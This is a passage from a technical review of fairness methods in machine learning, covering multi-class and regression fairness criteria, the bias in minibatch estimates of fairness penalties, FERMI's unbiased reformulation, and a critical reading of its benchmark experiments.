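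Grazioso and colleagues expect such cases to be very rare without targeted intervention. Training with a fairness penalty is a targeted intervention, so it could make them more likely. Accuracy for each class would show whether a model has stopped distinguishing two classes.

### Which binary methods carry over

Group thresholds don't carry over directly to targets with more than two values. A binary model gives each applicant one probability, so moving a group's threshold changes its approval rate in a predictable direction. A three-class model gives three probabilities, and the lender picks the most probable class. To change a group's rates, the lender can add an offset to each class's probability before comparing them. An applicant with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for no loan, a small loan and a full loan would normally be refused, but an offset of 0.10 for small loans would change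 the decision to a small loan. Each offset can affect the rates of all three classes, so the lender has to choose the offsets together.

A penalty on a single rate difference has a similar problem, because m classes give m differences and the method needs a rule for combining them. Numbering the classes 1 (refusal), 2 (small loan) and 3 (full loan) and equalising the groups' average predictions would not work, because a group that gets only small loans has the same average as one split equally between refusals and full loans.

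Penalties on the joint table of prediction and group extend easily to targets with more than two values. ERMI is a sum over every cell of that table, so its formula is the same for any number of classes. For equalized odds, FERMI uses one table per true label and weights the tables by how common the labels are. The amount of data limits this approach, since five classes and five groups give 25 cells to estimate for demographic parity and 125 for equalized odds.

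The 2018 reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues could not handle non-binary targets, as the FERMI paper's table of rival methods correctly shows. Zhang and colleagues have since extended the approach to any number of classes.

### The most accurate fair classifier

Zhang and colleagues derive the form of the most accurate classifier whose violations all stay within a chosen limit. For demographic parity, it gives each class j the score

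β_j(x) = η_j(x) + Σ μ_{j,s} · (1 − q_s(x) / p_s), summed over groups s

Here η_j(x) is the true probability of class j for a person with features x, q_s(x) is the probability that this person belongs to group s, and p_s is the group's share of the population. The classifier picks the class with the highest score and may break ties at random. The multipliers μ_{j,s}, one for each pair of class and group, keep the rates within the limit. A positive μ_{j,s} lowers the class-j score of people whose features suggest they belong to group s.

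This rule doesn't need the person's actual group at prediction time. If the features determine the group, the correction becomes a fixed offset for each class and group, like the lender's offsets above. With two classes, the rule then reduces to a threshold on η₁ for each group.

Zhang and colleagues turn this result into two algorithms, both called OptFair. The in-processing version alternates between training the model with a loss that depends on the true label, the predicted label and the group, and adjusting the multipliers according to the measured violations. The post-processing version takes a trained model, estimates the group probabilities with a second model and finds the multipliers by solving a convex optimisation problem. Both versions approach the best possible trade-off as the data grow and the training and estimation errors shrink.

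They tested OptFair on four datasets:

| Dataset | Target | Sensitive attribute | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 or not | Gender | Logistic regression |
| ENEM, 1.4 million Brazilian exam records | Exam score, cut into 5 classes | Race | Two-layer neural network |
| ACSIncome, 1.66 million US census records | Income, cut into 5 classes | Race, in 5 groups | One-layer neural network |
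| CelebA, 200,000 photographs | 4 combinations of smiling and having a big nose | Age | ResNet-10, an image network |

The in-processing baselines were adversarial debiasing, Weighted-ERM, FairBatch and a method that penalises an f-divergence between the groups' predictions. The post-processing baselines were FairProjection, LinearPost and FRAPPÉ. Zhang and colleagues left out methods that handle only two classes or need the sensitive attribute at prediction time, including the original reductions method. They also didn't test FERMI, so the experiments don't show whether newer multi-class methods improve on it.

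In the published trade-off curves, OptFair generally did better than the baselines, most clearly among the in-processing methods. Zhang and colleagues also give figures for their own method with the demographic parity limit set to 0.001:

| Dataset | In-processing: accuracy and violation | Post-processing: accuracy and violation |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.8%, 0.005 | 83.2%, 0.005 |
| ENEM | 29.6%, 0.019 | 27.5%, 0.006 |
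| ACSIncome | 47.0%, 0.026 | 44.3%, 0.055 |
| CelebA | 71.5%, 0.016 | 73.8%, 0.017 |

Every measured violation is above the limit, and on ACSIncome the post-processing version's violation is 55 times the limit. ACSIncome is so large that chance probably doesn't explain that gap, unless some racial groups are very small. A comparison should therefore plot the violation measured on test data, not the limit passed to the method.

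A second experiment increased the number of groups and classes on CelebA, with a limit of 0.05 on the equalized odds violation. With two groups and four classes, in-processing reduced the violation from 0.146 to 0.059 and accuracy from 75.8% to 75.2%. With eight groups and 16 classes, it reduced the violation from 0.714 to 0.348 and accuracy from 56.3% to 48.9%. The larger problem has 2,048 rates to compare. The test set has about 80,000 images, an average of 625 for each combination of group and true label. Rare combinations have far fewer, so some of the remaining violation is probably noise.

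Other recent comparisons use different baselines. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) compares its method with a 2024 method by Denis and colleagues, which it calls the state of the art for fair multi-class classification. Zhang and colleagues excluded that method because it needs the sensitive attribute at prediction time. The six-class experiments in *Fairness Meets Privacy* use 10,000 synthetic records, while its comparison on Adult has only two classes. Dentcheva and Tian compare their method with support-vector machines and other fairness methods. These comparisons overlap too little for their results to be combined into a single ranking.

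### Continuous targets

If the target is a number, such as income, demographic parity requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in every group. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) expresses this as a Kolmogorov distance of zero between the groups' predictions.

Researchers usually measure error by squared loss, which makes the cost of fairness easy to separate from other error. Let η be the best unconstrained prediction, the average outcome for people with the same features and group. For any other prediction f based on the same information,

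E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − η)²] + E[(η − f)²]

No predictor with this information can avoid the first term, so the second is all the error added by using f instead of η. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) therefore defines the best fair predictor as the one closest to η among those that satisfy parity.

Suppose two groups are of equal size, with best predictions spread evenly from $30,000 to $50,000 in group 1 and from $20,000 to $40,000 in group 2. The best fair solution keeps each person's rank within their group and moves both groups' predictions to the range from $25,000 to $45,000, which changes every prediction by $5,000. If the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was $10,000 before, it rises to about $11,200.

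Some methods aim for less than full parity. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) targets equal average predictions across groups, which can still leave very different shares of each group above a cut-off. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) enforces parity only above a chosen predicted value. This suits a scholarship that goes to the highest scorers, because differences among low scores don't affect who receives it.

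Equalized odds is harder to measure for a continuous target because few people share exactly the same true value, so one has to compare people with similar values. *FairReweighing* (2025) does this by estimating probability densities, and then reweights the training data. Rychener and colleagues also list risk parity, a criterion that compares the distributions of the model's losses in the two groups. Risk parity doesn't need people with matching true values, but with squared loss it treats a prediction that is $5,000 too high the same as one that is $5,000 too low.

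### Cutting a continuous target into classes

Researchers often avoid these difficulties by dividing the target into classes, as Lowy and colleagues did with the crime rate in the Communities and Crime experiment. This discards information about both error and fairness.

Ordinary classification error counts every mistake equally, so predicting "low" for a high-crime community counts the same as predicting "medium". It also ignores any error that leaves the prediction in the correct class. Likewise, the 47% accuracy on ACSIncome doesn't show whether the other 53% of predictions were off by one income class or four.

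The measured violation depends on the cut points, just as a gap in hard decisions depends on the threshold. Suppose crime rates run from 0 to 1, with cut points at one third and two thirds. Predicting 0.32 for every community in one group and 0.34 for every community in another gives a demographic parity gap of 1, while predicting 0.35 and 0.65 gives no gap.

The largest gap between groups also depends on the number of classes. Suppose 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 2 have predictions in the upper half of the scale, and each group's predictions are spread evenly within each half. With two classes, the gap is 0.50. With ten equal classes, each upper class contains 15% of group 1 and 5% of group 2, so the largest gap is 0.10 even though the predictions haven't changed. For two groups of equal size, ERMI is 0.25 in both cases, and splitting classes further can never lower its true value. A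 limit on the largest gap is therefore easier to meet when a benchmark has more classes, and violations are comparable only when the classes are the same.

For these reasons, a benchmark needs to report its cut points. In describing their experiment, Lowy and colleagues name the three classes but not the boundaries between them. If the original numbers are available, the benchmark should also report squared error and the gap between whole distributions, and test whether the ranking of methods holds with other cut points.

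Readers need the class balance to interpret the error, because it determines the error of always predicting the most common class. If 70% of communities have low crime, this baseline has an error of 30%, and a method with an error of 35% is worse. If the three classes are equally common, the baseline's error is 67%, and the same method is far better. The accuracy of 29.6% on ENEM would be about ten points above guessing if its five classes were equally common. A benchmark should also give the class counts within each group, because they show how many people each row of the confusion matrix represents.

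Finally, the benchmark should report the violation for each class. Dentcheva and Tian note that some papers take the largest gap between groups for each class and average over classes, while others also average over groups. In the first loan example, the gaps for refusals, small loans and full loans are 0, 0.30 and 0.30, so the maximum is 0.30 and the mean is 0.20. With the separate values, readers can compute either figure and see whether a violation concerns full loans or only the choice between two similar outcomes.

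## Why minibatch gradients of a fairness penalty are biased, and the remedies

With more groups or classes, there are fewer people from which to estimate each rate. Minibatch training has the same problem at every update, because a minibatch often contains only a few dozen people. For the average loss, a small minibatch only adds noise, which largely cancels out over many updates. For a fairness penalty, it also adds a systematic error, which Lowy and colleagues designed FERMI to avoid.

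### Where the bias comes from

The average loss has one term per person, but a violation metric is usually a nonlinear function of group rates. Take the squared gap in approval rates, (r₁ − r₂)², and suppose a random minibatch contains n₁ people from group 1 and n₂ from group 2. Let r̂₁ and r̂₂ be the approval rates in the minibatch. Each of them is correct on average, and so is their difference. But the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

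E[(r̂₁ − r̂₂)²] = (r₁ − r₂)² + Var(r̂₁ − r̂₂)

The approval rate among n people who each have an approval chance of r has a variance of r(1 − r)/n. The two groups' samples are independent, so their variances add up:

E[(r̂₁ − r̂₂)²] = (r₁ − r₂)² + r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂

The plug-in estimate is therefore too high by the last two terms. If both groups have a true approval rate of 0.5 and the minibatch contains 8 people from each, the excess is 0.25/8 + 0.25/8 = 0.0625. That is the squared value of a gap of 0.25, although the true gap is zero. The excess shrinks only in proportion to the number of people:

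| People per group | Average squared gap in the minibatch | Gap with that square |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.0156 | 0.125 |
| 128 | 0.0039 | 0.0625 |

Rychener and colleagues prove a more general version. For every distance in the family they study, which includes the Kolmogorov distance and MMD, the distance between the groups' scores in a random sample is on average at least as large as the true distance. If the true distance is zero, the sample distance is on average larger unless the model gives everyone the same score.

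An excess that was the same for every model would not affect training, because a constant has no gradient. This excess depends on the model. Training uses soft predictions, for which the extra terms become v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the predicted probabilities within each group. With fixed n₁ and n₂, the average minibatch gradient is thus the exact gradient of a different objective:

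L(θ) + λ · [(r₁ − r₂)² + v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂]

A model can lower the two added terms by giving everyone in a group nearly the same probability. Suppose that in both groups, half of the applicants have a 0.9 chance of repaying and the other half a 0.1 chance. One model predicts these chances exactly, and another predicts 0.7 and 0.3 instead. Both have a true gap of zero. With 8 people per group and a fairness weight of 10, the averages are:

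| Predictions | Log loss | True penalty | Minibatch penalty | Loss plus minibatch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.725 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.441 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.541 |

The model with the less extreme predictions is less accurate and no fairer, yet minibatch training favours it. With 80 people per group, the minibatch penalties fall to 0.04 and 0.01, and the more accurate model has the lower total again.

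Small groups cause a further problem. If a group makes up 1% of the data, about 53% of random minibatches of 64 contain none of its members, so its rate in those minibatches is undefined.

Plug-in ERMI fails completely at a minibatch size of one. Suppose the only person in the minibatch belongs to group s, and the model gives class j the probability F_j. The minibatch frequencies are then P(j, s) = F_j, P(j) = F_j and P(s) = 1, so

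ERMI = Σ F_j² / (F_j · 1) − 1 = Σ F_j − 1 = 0

because the probabilities add up to one. The estimate is zero for every model, so its gradient is zero too, and even an enormous fairness weight has no effect. Replacing the minibatch frequency of the group with its share in the whole dataset doesn't help, since the estimate becomes 1/P(s) − 1, which is also constant. The plug-in gradient likewise vanishes in any larger minibatch whose members all belong to one group.

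### How FERMI turns ERMI into a sum over people

FERMI avoids the problem by rewriting ERMI as the maximum of an average with one term per person. The derivation starts from a fact about single numbers. For any a and any b > 0,

a²/b = max over w of (2wa − w²b)

Setting the derivative 2a − 2wb to zero gives w = a/b, and substituting it gives a²/b. This form is useful because a and b appear inside the maximum only to the first power.

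ERMI is a sum of terms P(j, s)² / (P(j) · P(s)), minus one. In each term, let a = P(j, s)/√P(s) and b = P(j), and give the term its own w. These numbers form a matrix W with one row per group and one column per class:

ERMI = max over W of Σ [2 · W(s, j) · P(j, s)/√P(s) − W(s, j)² · P(j)] − 1

Lowy and colleagues prove the same result in matrix notation. The best W has the entries a/b, which are

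W\*(s, j) = P(j, s) / (P(j) · √P(s))

Each entry is group s's share of the people for whom the model predicts class j, divided by the square root of the group's overall share.

The group shares P(s) don't depend on the model, so the algorithm counts them once before training. P(j) is the average of F_j over all records, and P(j, s) is the same average with zeros for people outside group s. Once W is fixed, the whole expression is therefore an average over records. Person i, who has features xᵢ and belongs to group sᵢ, contributes

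ψᵢ = Σ F_j(xᵢ) · c(sᵢ, j) − 1, summed over classes j

where

c(s, j) = 2 · W(s, j)/√P(s) − Σ W(t, j)², summed over all groups t

The number c(s, j) is the weight the penalty gives to predicting class j for a member of group s. Model A from the discussion of violation metrics approves 60% of one half of the applicants and 40% of the other half. At the best W, the weight is 1.36 for approving someone in the favoured group or refusing someone in the other group, and 0.56 for the opposite decisions. Raising the approval probability of a person in the favoured group therefore increases the penalty at a rate of 1.36 − 0.56 = 0.80, and raising it for a person in the other group lowers the penalty at the same rate, so even a minibatch with a single applicant now gives a useful gradient.

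Replacing ERMI with this expression changes training from a minimisation into a min-max problem:

min over θ, max over W of the average of ℓᵢ(θ) + λ · ψᵢ(θ, W)

FERMI solves it by stochastic gradient descent-ascent:

1. Compute the group shares from the whole dataset and set W to zero.
2. Draw a random minibatch.
3. Move θ a small step against the minibatch average of ∇ℓᵢ + λ∇ψᵢ, holding W fixed.
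4. Move W a small step in the direction that increases the minibatch average of ψᵢ, holding θ fixed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the θ from a randomly chosen iteration.

While W is zero, every ψᵢ equals −1 and has no gradient, so the first update improves only accuracy. After that, each person in a minibatch moves the entry W(s, j) by an amount proportional to

F_j(xᵢ) · (1[sᵢ = s]/√P(s) − W(s, j))

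where 1[sᵢ = s] is 1 for members of group s and 0 for everyone else. Over many minibatches, this pulls W(s, j) towards its best value. W therefore keeps information from earlier minibatches, and the charges for a rare group remain available when the current minibatch contains none of its members.

The version that Lowy and colleagues analyse also keeps W inside a bounded region, which their proof requires. They left this step out of their experiments.

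### What exactly is unbiased

Lowy and colleagues prove that if one draws a record at random from the dataset, the gradients of ℓᵢ + λψᵢ with respect to θ and W equal, on average, the gradients of FERMI's min-max objective at the current θ and W. The θ gradient is also an unbiased gradient of the loss plus λ times ERMI if W has its best value for the current θ, but W usually hasn't reached that value during training.

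The difference can be large early in training. For model A, if every entry of W is half of its best value, the charges for approval and refusal differ by 0.40 instead of 0.80, so the penalty's gradient is half as large as it should be. A larger minibatch would not correct this. W has to approach its best value faster than θ changes, which is why the theory prescribes a larger step size for W.

The other qualification is that the proof of unbiasedness covers only ERMI on the training data, not ERMI in the population that new people come from. On the training data, ERMI is a plug-in estimate, so, as with the 20 groups of 25 people, it is above zero on average even when predictions and groups are independent in the population. For the population, Lowy and colleagues prove only that the average of ψᵢ at a fixed W approaches the correct value as the dataset grows. The error at a fixed W comes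 from the estimated group shares, which enter through a square root. It is well below 1% for a group with 320 of 32,000 records, but it can be substantial for a group with only a few records.

A second theorem covers training on the population objective. It applies only to a version of FERMI that uses each record once, so it does not cover training that passes over the data repeatedly. It also requires the dataset to exceed a certain size, but gives no formula for that size.

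The FERMI paper's comparison of methods has a column for stochastic algorithms, with a second mark for unbiased gradients. That column needs careful reading because it marks a mutual-information method by Cho, Hwang and Suh as having unbiased gradients, while the paper's introduction lists the same method among those with no straightforward unbiased estimate.

### Assumptions and rates of convergence

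Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI reaches a point where the gradient of the training objective has an average length of at most ε. Their theorem assumes that:

- the loss and the predicted probabilities change at a bounded rate as θ changes, and so do their gradients;
- every group has at least one record;
- the model's average predicted probability for each class stays above some fixed positive number throughout training.

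The last assumption keeps the objective sufficiently curved in W. This curvature is proportional to λ times the predicted share of the rarest class. If the model almost never predicts a class, the objective is nearly flat in the column of W for that class, and W converges slowly. Lowy and colleagues consider the assumption typical in practice and show that FERMI converges without it, but more slowly.

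The number of single-record gradients that each version needs grows as follows when ε shrinks, with N the number of training records:

| Version | Order of growth | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Any minibatch size | ε⁻⁵ | 32 times as many |
| Minibatches of order ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ | 16 times as many |
| Whole dataset at every step | N · ε⁻² | 4 times as many |
| Any minibatch size, without the assumption on class shares | ε⁻⁸ | 256 times as many |

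The constants in these bounds can also be large. At a minibatch size of one, the bound grows with the cube of the ratio of the objective's maximum curvature to its minimum curvature in W. Small groups and rarely predicted classes increase this ratio. An unbiased gradient can still be very noisy, since the bound on its variance grows with λ² and with the number of groups and classes, and is higher when the smallest group is rarer.

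The rewriting is not specific to ERMI. Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023), in *f-FERM*, extend it to the f-divergences, a family of measures of the form

Σ P(j) · P(s) · f( P(j, s) / (P(j) · P(s)) )

where f is a convex function. ERMI uses f(t) = (t − 1)², and Shannon mutual information uses f(t) = t · ln t. Standard convex analysis gives f(t) = max over A of (A · t − f\*(A)), where f\* is another function that one can compute from f. Multiplying by P(j) · P(s) turns each term into

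max over A of [A · P(j, s) − f\*(A) · P(j) · P(s)]

The model's probabilities again appear only to the first power, so the objective is a sum over records once A is fixed. For mutual information, f\*(A) is e^(A − 1), and for ERMI it is A + A²/4. The same construction works for total variation, reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and squared Hellinger distance. The general guarantee is of order ε⁻⁸, which improves to ε⁻⁵ for ERMI because its objective curves more strongly in A.

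### Other ways to remove the bias

The gradient of the squared gap is a product:

∇(r₁ − r₂)² = 2 · (r₁ − r₂) · (∇r₁ − ∇r₂)

A minibatch can estimate each factor without bias, but the product of two estimates from the same people is biased because the estimates' errors are correlated. Several remedies remove this correlation without an auxiliary matrix like W.

One option is to compute the first factor exactly. Baharlouei and colleagues do this in a variant of *f-FERM* for test data that differ somewhat from the training data. They run the model on the whole dataset to obtain the rates, and use a minibatch only for the gradients of those rates. Running a model takes much less memory than computing gradients through it, so this can work for large models, but each update requires a prediction for every record in the dataset.

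An option that takes less computation is to estimate the gradient's two factors from different people. SSL-ALM, a constrained training algorithm that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, includes a penalty on the squared constraint value C², whose gradient contains the product C · ∇C. As Kliachkin and colleagues describe it, the algorithm estimates C from one sample and ∇C from another, independent sample. The average of the product then equals the product of the averages at any sample size.

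This requires C to be an average that a sample can estimate without bias. Kliachkin and colleagues limit the difference in average loss between groups, which they estimate by drawing the same number of people from each group. Their printed update brings back a small bias because it uses the same sample to adjust the constraint's multiplier and to estimate the gradient that the multiplier then scales. This bias is proportional to the multiplier's step size, which was 0.05 in their two-group experiment, where the squared constraint had a weight of 1. The convergence theory for SSL-ALM also assumes that the constraints are linear, but constraints on a neural network's losses are not. Kliachkin and colleagues state that no algorithm yet has a guarantee for the general problem of training neural networks under fairness constraints.

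Sampling a fixed number of people from each group removes the bias from the estimated difference in soft approval rates, but not from its square. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, prove that such a minibatch gives an unbiased estimate of the difference. Neither group can be missing, so the difference is always defined. This suits constraints that are linear in the rates, such as one that keeps each group's rate at or above 80% of the other's. In their experiments, however, they penalize the squared difference, which their theorem doesn't cover. With 8 people from each group, the squared difference is still too high by (v₁ + v₂)/8 on average, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the soft approvals within each group.

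Fixing the number of examples from each group in a minibatch can also distort the loss term. The training portion of Adult that Khatti and colleagues used contains 17,436 men and 8,612 women, so minibatches with equal numbers of each would give women half of the weight in the average loss instead of a third. Weighting each group's loss by its true share avoids this, as does estimating the loss from a separate, ordinary minibatch.

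Rychener and colleagues remove the bias from the squared difference itself by averaging only over pairs of different people. The plug-in estimate of r₁² averages the product of two outcomes over all pairs in group 1, including each person paired with themselves, and these self-pairs make it too large on average. Leaving them out is the same as subtracting r̂(1 − r̂)/(n − 1) for each group, the correction that Lum, Zhang and Bower applied to variances across groups. If a minibatch has 4 approvals among 8 people in each group, the corrected squared gap is −0.071. A single estimate can be negative, but the errors cancel on average. Rychener and colleagues apply this idea to squared MMD, where kernel values of pairs replace the products.

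The correction needs at least two people from each group, which an ordinary random minibatch may not contain. For a continuing stream of data, Rychener and colleagues therefore keep drawing people until the minibatch reaches its target size and contains two from each group. This rule introduces a new bias in the average loss, because when the minibatch has to grow beyond its target size, the last person drawn comes from the scarcer group, which is then overrepresented.

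They correct for this with weights. Suppose the target is 8 and the second woman is the 11th person to arrive. Each of the 9 men then gets a weight of 11/10, and each of the 2 women gets 11/20. Together the two women count as much as one man, as if the second woman had not been counted. With these weights, both the loss gradient and the penalty gradient are unbiased for the population, a stronger property than FERMI's. However, the method covers only two groups and only squared MMD and the closely related squared L² distance. Its memory use also grows with the square of the minibatch size.

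For a fixed dataset, they use a simpler version that draws from each group in proportion to its size. A minibatch then needs more than 100 people to include two members of a group that makes up 1% of the dataset. If the number to draw from each group isn't whole, rounding it slightly changes the groups' weights in the loss, unless one reweights the loss.

A more general technique works even if no formula for the bias exists. The Stochastic Ghost method, which Facchinei and Kungurtsev proposed in 2023, finds each update by solving a small optimisation problem whose inputs are minibatch estimates. The solution depends on these inputs nonlinearly, so it is biased. To correct it, the method varies the minibatch size at random, as Kliachkin and colleagues explain:

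1. Draw a whole number K ≥ 0 with probability P(K) = (1 − p₀)^K · p₀.
2. Draw a minibatch of 2^(K+1) records and split it into two halves.
3. Compute the update d from the whole minibatch and from each half.
4. Subtract the average of the two half-minibatch updates from the whole-minibatch update, and divide the result by P(K).
5. Add the update computed from one separate record.

The squared gap between two groups with equal true rates of 0.5 shows why this works. With one person per group, the plug-in estimate averages 0.5. Doubling the sample to two per group lowers the average by 0.25, the next doubling lowers it by 0.125, and so on. These changes add up to −0.5, which brings the average to the true value of zero. Each update includes only one randomly chosen change, but dividing that change by its probability of being chosen makes its average equal to the full sum.

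The drawbacks are that the amount of computation varies between updates and the gradient estimates have high variance. With p₀ = 0.6, the larger minibatch has 6 records on average, but about one update in a hundred uses 64 or more. A higher p₀ makes large minibatches rarer, but the method then divides their corrections by smaller probabilities, which makes the corrections noisier.

*FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) avoids a penalty by changing how often minibatches include each group. If the sampler draws record i with probability qᵢ, an ordinary minibatch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a reweighted loss, Σ qᵢ · ℓᵢ. For equal opportunity with two groups, after each pass through the data, FairBatch compares the groups' losses among people with the advantaged label. It then slightly raises the sampling probability of the group with the higher loss and lowers that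 of the other.

The inner training loop is therefore standard stochastic gradient descent, and its gradients are unbiased for whatever weights are in use. The nonlinear comparison between groups happens only once per pass. Roh and colleagues prove that this search comes close to the best sampling probability for a single fairness gap under conditions that convex losses usually meet, but they have no guarantee for neural networks. With more than two groups, their implementation compares only neighbouring groups in a list. If each neighbouring pair differs by at most δ, the first and last of k groups can still differ by (k − 1) · δ.

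### Whether training needs unbiased gradients

Chen and Luss mainly show that a biased gradient estimate can give the same convergence behaviour as an unbiased one if it approaches the true gradient as the sample grows. Baharlouei and colleagues cite them in *f-FERM*, among others, for a less favourable claim, that biased gradients prevent stochastic gradient descent from converging even on well-behaved objectives. Plug-in estimates of fairness penalties normally do approach the true gradient as the sample grows, so the practical question is how large the minibatch must be.

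For the squared gap, whether a minibatch is large enough depends on how the added terms λ · (v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂) compare with differences in loss between models. In the example with repayment chances of 0.9 and 0.1, 8 people per group were too few and 80 were enough. A larger fairness weight requires a proportionally larger minibatch, so the bias does most harm at the strict end of a trade-off curve. A rare group also requires a larger minibatch, because its n stays small even when the minibatch is large. Using the whole dataset in each step, which is easy for logistic regression on Adult, eliminates the minibatch bias.

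Noise can also matter more than bias in a short run. With 8 people per group and true rates of 0.5, the plug-in squared gap has a bias of 0.0625 and a standard deviation of about 0.086, so noise is the larger error in a single minibatch. Averaging over 100 minibatches reduces the standard deviation to about 0.009 if the model barely changes, while the bias stays at 0.0625. If training stops early, an unbiased method with much noisier gradients, which randomising minibatch sizes can produce, may therefore do worse than a slightly biased one.

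FERMI's convergence rates give no reason to prefer very small minibatches on a dataset the size of Adult, which has 32,000 training records. If one ignores the constants, reaching ε = 0.01 with a minibatch size of one takes 10¹⁰ single-record gradients, or more than 300,000 passes through the data. Using the whole dataset at every step takes 10,000 passes. Minibatches of about 10,000 records need the fewest passes, about 3,100 (10⁸ gradients). These figures are upper bounds, and actual training may converge much faster.

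The theorem of Lowy and colleagues requires a larger step size for W than for the model, but the *f-FERM* experiments used a step size for the auxiliary matrix that was ten times smaller than the model's.

Even full convergence doesn't imply a better trade-off curve. Both guarantees concern a stationary point, where the objective is nearly flat, but that point may be a poor local minimum or a saddle point. Lowy and colleagues say that FERMI can efficiently achieve any trade-off between accuracy and ERMI, but they restrict this claim in a footnote to cases where a stationary point is close to a minimum. The guarantees also apply to the training loss and to ERMI on soft predictions, whereas trade-off plots show test error and another violation metric. A method without any guarantee may therefore reach lower error and lower violation.

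## Whether gradient bias changes which method wins

Theory doesn't settle whether biased gradients hurt performance enough to change how the methods rank, so the evidence has to come from experiments that vary the batch size. Most of these come from Lowy and colleagues. FERMI's lead tended to grow as the minibatches shrank, which fits their view that biased gradients make the other methods perform worse. But FERMI also led when every method used the whole dataset at each step, which removes minibatch bias, so at least part of the lead has another cause.

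### The full-batch lead on Adult

For the full-batch comparison, Lowy and colleagues trained logistic regression models on the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They used full batches because most existing methods can't train on minibatches. They trained each FERMI model for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate between 0.0005 and 0.01. FERMI's tradeoff curve dominated every competing method's on demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity.

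The paper gives no confidence intervals for Adult because the dataset comes with a fixed test set. With about 16,000 test records, an error rate of 15% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so very small gaps between curves could be due to chance.

The comparison plots the methods of Mary and colleagues and Baharlouei and colleagues as a single curve. With two groups and two labels, ERMI equals the squared Rényi correlation, so a competitor that computes this correlation exactly from the same soft predictions has the same training objective as FERMI. Any gap between its curve and FERMI's must then come from the solver, the step size, the stopping time or the fairness weights tried. If the competitor approximates the correlation, as Mary and colleagues do with kernels, the approximation could also contribute to the gap.

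Lowy and colleagues offer three explanations of their own:

- **A better estimate.** FERMI's training objective approaches the population objective as the dataset grows. But with 32,000 records, the plug-in estimate of ERMI is too high by at most about 0.00003 for independent predictions, which leaves almost nothing to improve.
- **A better penalty.** ERMI bounds other violation metrics. This can't explain a lead over methods that also minimise ERMI.
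- **Easier optimisation.** ERMI is smooth and cheap to compute, whereas Rényi correlation generally requires a singular value. This is plausible, but it concerns the solver and not the bias of minibatch gradients.

They leave it to future work to find out which factors matter most.

### Minibatches of 1 to 64

In a second experiment on Adult, Lowy and colleagues reduced the batch size to between 1 and 64 and compared FERMI with three methods that can train on minibatches. FERMI had the best curve for demographic parity at every size. With minibatches of four, it almost matched its own full-batch curve. With minibatches of one, no other method beat a baseline that always predicts the majority label.

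The result at minibatch size one isn't very informative about realistic training, because plug-in ERMI is zero for every model at that size and a method that relies on it can't trace a trade-off curve. FERMI's result at size four is more informative. It shows that the auxiliary matrix W can collect enough information across small minibatches to make large ones unnecessary.

Comparing each method with its own full-batch curve would show how much of FERMI's lead comes from small minibatches. If FERMI's error is two points lower than another method's with full batches and three points lower at a batch size of 64, the smaller minibatches account for only one point of the lead.

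The number of updates also matters. Lowy and colleagues give 2,000 updates for the full-batch runs but no figure for the minibatch runs. If they used 2,000 throughout, the amount of data would have varied enormously:

| Minibatch size | Records processed in 2,000 updates | Passes through Adult |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 128,000 | 4 |
| 32,000 (full) | 64 million | 2,000 |

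Methods that learn slowly would then look worse at small batch sizes even if their gradients were unbiased. This would affect FERMI too, because W starts at zero and needs many updates to approach its best value.

It is also unclear which methods were compared. The text lists a method by Cho, Hwang and Suh based on kernel density estimates, but the plot's caption cites their mutual-information method, which the paper's table marks as having unbiased gradients. If the caption is right, a method with supposedly unbiased gradients also failed to beat the naive baseline at size one, so bias can't be the only reason for such failures.

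### Toxic comments and coloured digits

In the toxic-comment experiment, Lowy and colleagues used the same network as MinDiff, a method by Prost and colleagues that penalises the maximum mean discrepancy between two groups' scores. FERMI and MinDiff performed about equally well with minibatches of 128, but FERMI had the better trade-off with minibatches of 16.

This is closer to a test of whether batch size changes a ranking, since the two methods start out level. However, it covers only two batch sizes, and the methods differ in their penalties as well as their gradient estimates. The paper also describes the performance measure both as test error and as the overall false positive rate. If the measure was the false positive rate, a network that never flags a comment would score perfectly on both axes.

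The largest effect appeared on coloured digits. In the training set, the colour of each handwritten digit depends only on which digit it is, while the test images are black and white. A network that learns to classify by colour has a test error of about 80%. Lowy and colleagues treated colour as the sensitive attribute and penalised dependence between colour and prediction, so that the network would have to rely on shape. FERMI reduced the test error to about 30%.

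A further experiment varied the batch size, with the best fairness weight for each method chosen on a validation set. The three competing methods lost 10 to 20 percentage points as the minibatches became small. At a batch size of 64, FERMI led by more than 20 points, and it still beat the others when they used minibatches of over 1,000.

That last result is consistent with bias even though 1,000 is a large minibatch, because the excess in plug-in ERMI grows with the number of groups and classes. Ten colours and ten digits make a much larger table than two groups and two labels. For independent predictions, the excess is up to 1.3 for 64 digits and 0.08 for 1,000, compared with 0.016 for 64 people in a two-by-two table. A minibatch of 1,000 digits therefore has about as much bias as one of 13 people on Adult. The results on coloured digits are the best evidence that bias can cause large losses,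 although they concern performance on a different kind of image, not error at a given level of unfairness.

In the experiment, using minibatches of 512 also made each step about 100 times faster than a full-batch step, and training as a whole about 40 times faster.

### Missing attributes and failure to converge

Lowy and colleagues also hid 90% of the gender entries in Adult at random, leaving about 3,000 people whose gender the methods could use. FERMI did only slightly worse than when it was trained with every entry, while the other methods barely beat the naive baseline. Lowy and colleagues suspect that FERMI did better because its gradient estimate remains unbiased when entries are missing completely at random.

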